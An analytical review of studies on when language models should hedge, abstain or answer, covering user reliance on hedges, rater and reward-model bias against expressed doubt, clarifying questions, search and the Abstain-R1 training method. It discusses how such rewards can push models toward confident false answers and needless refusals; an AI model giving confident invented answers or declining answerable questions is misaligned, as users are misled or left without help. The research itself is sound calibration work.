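A warning helps only if people act on it. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. Those who saw expressions of doubt, particularly in the first person, relied less on wrong answers and got more of the questions right.

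*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a game about obscure capital cities. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the capital up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and looked the capital up after about 90% of the hedged ones. Plain openings such as "The answer is" had the same effect as confident ones, so an answer that omits the model's uncertainty comes across as confident.

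Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When the hedges always marked wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. This shows how well people can use an accurate signal, but it doesn't measure how much current models help them, because real models hedge less accurately.

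The form of the warning also affects how people use an answer. A large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays at several levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them spot its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead of checking.

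### Do human ratings favor confident answers?

People rate a false answer well above a refusal, even when they suspect the answer is false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 responses to general questions about subjects such as health and law. One group saw nine correct answers and nine invented ones. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question", with or without a short reason.

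On a five-point satisfaction scale, unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, compared with about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones, both inferred from the published averages. Participants noticed that the false answers were worse, rating them about 0.8 points lower for accuracy. Giving a reason for refusing, such as not having found enough relevant information, raised the score for refusals to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

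If a developer used these scores as a training reward, rescaled so that an unexplained refusal earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1, a false answer would earn about 0.7. The error penalty in the threshold rule would then be negative, and the model would do best by answering even when it had no chance of being right. Scoring false answers above unexplained refusals reverses part of OpenAI's ranking. But the participants had no stake in the answers, and they rated responses one at a time. Raters who compare two responses and check the facts might prefer the refusal.

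Data that developers have used for training show a smaller bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined public datasets in which raters had chosen one of two responses. Hedged wording appeared in 5.0% of the rejected responses and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Emphatically confident wording was also slightly more common in the rejected responses, so although the raters disliked doubt, they didn't favor displays of certainty. They may also have rejected some hedged responses for being wrong. In the same study's multiple-choice tests, models were right in 32% of their hedged answers and 53% of their confident ones.

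A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. The researchers gave it questions about capitals with only the opening of a reply, so correctness couldn't affect the score. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Scoring unfinished replies is odd, and the reward model is an old open-source one. Still, the result fits the pattern in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, where the base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty and the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite.

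*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one, but it presents no data of its own. There is good evidence for a penalty on expressing doubt, but the size of its effect on current commercial models is unknown because their developers also use other rewards.

### Would users leave?

The commercial argument against abstention is that people will abandon an assistant that keeps declining to answer and use one that always answers. One participant in the AVA study warned that after repeated "I don't know" responses, "I'm just going to go and use Google". But another found such responses very useful and called them "half of the answer".

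The experiment by Nahar and colleagues supports the argument less than its satisfaction scores suggest. After the 18 responses, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and intention to use it in the future. The average rating was about the same whether the system had refused none, 11% or 22% of the questions. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on the five-point scale.

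What people say they intend to do after a paid session of about 17 minutes is weak evidence about whether they would stay for months, especially with no rival assistant on offer. The refusal rates were also far below the 52% that Kalai and colleagues reported for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, so the same model would presumably decline much less often in ordinary use. The commercial risk therefore depends on how often people ask questions the model can't answer, which test scores don't measure.

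Participants in this experiment also did not rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as any more accurate than those of a system that never refused. If users don't notice that a cautious model's answers are more reliable, a company that trains for caution makes users less satisfied without increasing their trust.

### Errors that nobody notices

The usual reply to the commercial argument is that a wrong answer harms the user more than a missing one. A false date looks just like a true one, so it doesn't prompt the user to look elsewhere, as "I don't know" does.

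People miss most factual errors in some settings. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed a response that contradicted one of its own sources, and only one identified the error. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI-generated persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the invented answers more than half of the time. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people rarely check model output systematically and tend to trust text with references, even if the references are fabricated or irrelevant.

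Confident errors can also make later answers less useful. In the capital-city game, one group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, although the assistant's hedging was accurate by then. Another group saw five right answers that were needlessly hedged. They chose correctly 66% of the time at first but 98% later. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had 25 players and the assistant was fictional, but counting each error once may understate the harm it does.

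The argument for saying "I don't know" is strongest when errors are harmful and hard to spot, as with a question about a dose. An unnoticed mistake about a song does almost no harm, so users are reasonable to be dissatisfied when a model doesn't answer questions like that.

### Hedged and less specific answers

A hedge lets a model share an answer that it would otherwise have to withhold. Suppose a plain wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model should answer plainly only when it is at least 75% sure. If a hedged right answer is worth 0.8, because the user spends time checking it, and a hedged wrong one costs only 1, because checking often exposes it, the best policy has three ranges:

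| Chance of being right | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 56% | "I don't know" |
| 56% to 91% | A hedged answer |
| Above 91% | A plain answer |

The user now also gets the answers between 56% and 75%, and a warning on those between 75% and 91%. This eases the tradeoff but takes some of the user's time, depending on what they do with the hedge. The people in the first capital-city game looked up about 90% of the hedged answers, so for users like them a hedge is hardly different from "I don't know". Hedges also have to reflect the model's real chance of being right, because users can't tell which answers to check if the model hedges everything.

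A less specific answer can avoid the extra checking. If a model needs 75% confidence to answer, and it gives 1972 a 40% chance and the years 1970 to 1974 a combined 85% chance, it can't name the year but can say "the early 1970s". OpenAI recommends this for uncertain numbers. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the model should say "over 100" or give a range of 100 to 150 rather than claim exactly 127. It should also leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. Losing precision is fine for a casual question, but an approximate answer doesn't help the parent who needs a dose.

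### Clarifying questions and searches

If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medication. It counts both saying "I can't answer that" and guessing ibuprofen as violations. But a model asked for popular colleges in Rochester should assume Rochester, New York, and say so, because correcting a wrong assumption is easier for the user than answering a needless question.

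Asking the user helps only when they have the missing information, so it doesn't help with a birthday that neither the user nor the model knows. It also takes some of the user's attention, and Zheng and colleagues found a less obvious drawback in an experiment. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three responses each person saw broke a stated requirement.

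| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants who had answered clarifying questions accepted more responses, both good and faulty, so they were no better at telling the two apart. They accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the fault concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. Part of the effect may come from the responses matching their preferences, which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of being asked. A clarifying question can therefore make a response fit the user better but also make its remaining errors harder to catch.

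Search eases the tradeoff the most because it adds knowledge, whereas other methods only change how the model responds when it lacks knowledge. Browsing, for example, removed most of o3's errors on PersonQA. But a search makes the user wait and costs money to run. OpenAI tells models to try context and outside sources before asking the user a question.

If a search doesn't settle the question, the model again has to choose between giving a likely answer and saying "I don't know". *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that abstention then depended heavily on how earlier turns in the conversation were worded. With neutral evidence, a confident claim in an earlier assistant turn lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 32 percentage points. A user insisting on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 points, though this may partly be because the user had asked for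 a confirmation that the model couldn't give.

Users also have to check the sources an answer cites. According to the summary of earlier experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants opened a source for fewer than half of the responses.

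### Saying what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (*Findings of ACL 2026*) tries to make abstentions more useful by training a model to explain them. One test problem requires the value of x² + y but never defines y. If the model only says "I don't know", the user has to find the flaw, so a good response points out that y is undefined.

Liang and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and had it imitate example responses written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable one, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. These are the results on their own test:

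| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without the reward for naming | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
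| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't reduce performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. But Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer correct answers per hundred than the version trained without unanswerable questions, so explaining abstentions did not prevent the usual loss of correct answers from training a model to abstain. The reward for naming the missing information added only about 5 points to the last column. The imitation stage mattered more, since the figure in that column was 8.5% without it.

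The reward also ranks a wrong answer above "I don't know" on answerable questions, the reverse of OpenAI's ranking. It therefore trains the model to recognize faulty questions, but not to admit when it can't recall a fact. When a question is faulty, a good explanation saves the user from having to work out why, but the user still has to supply the value of y.
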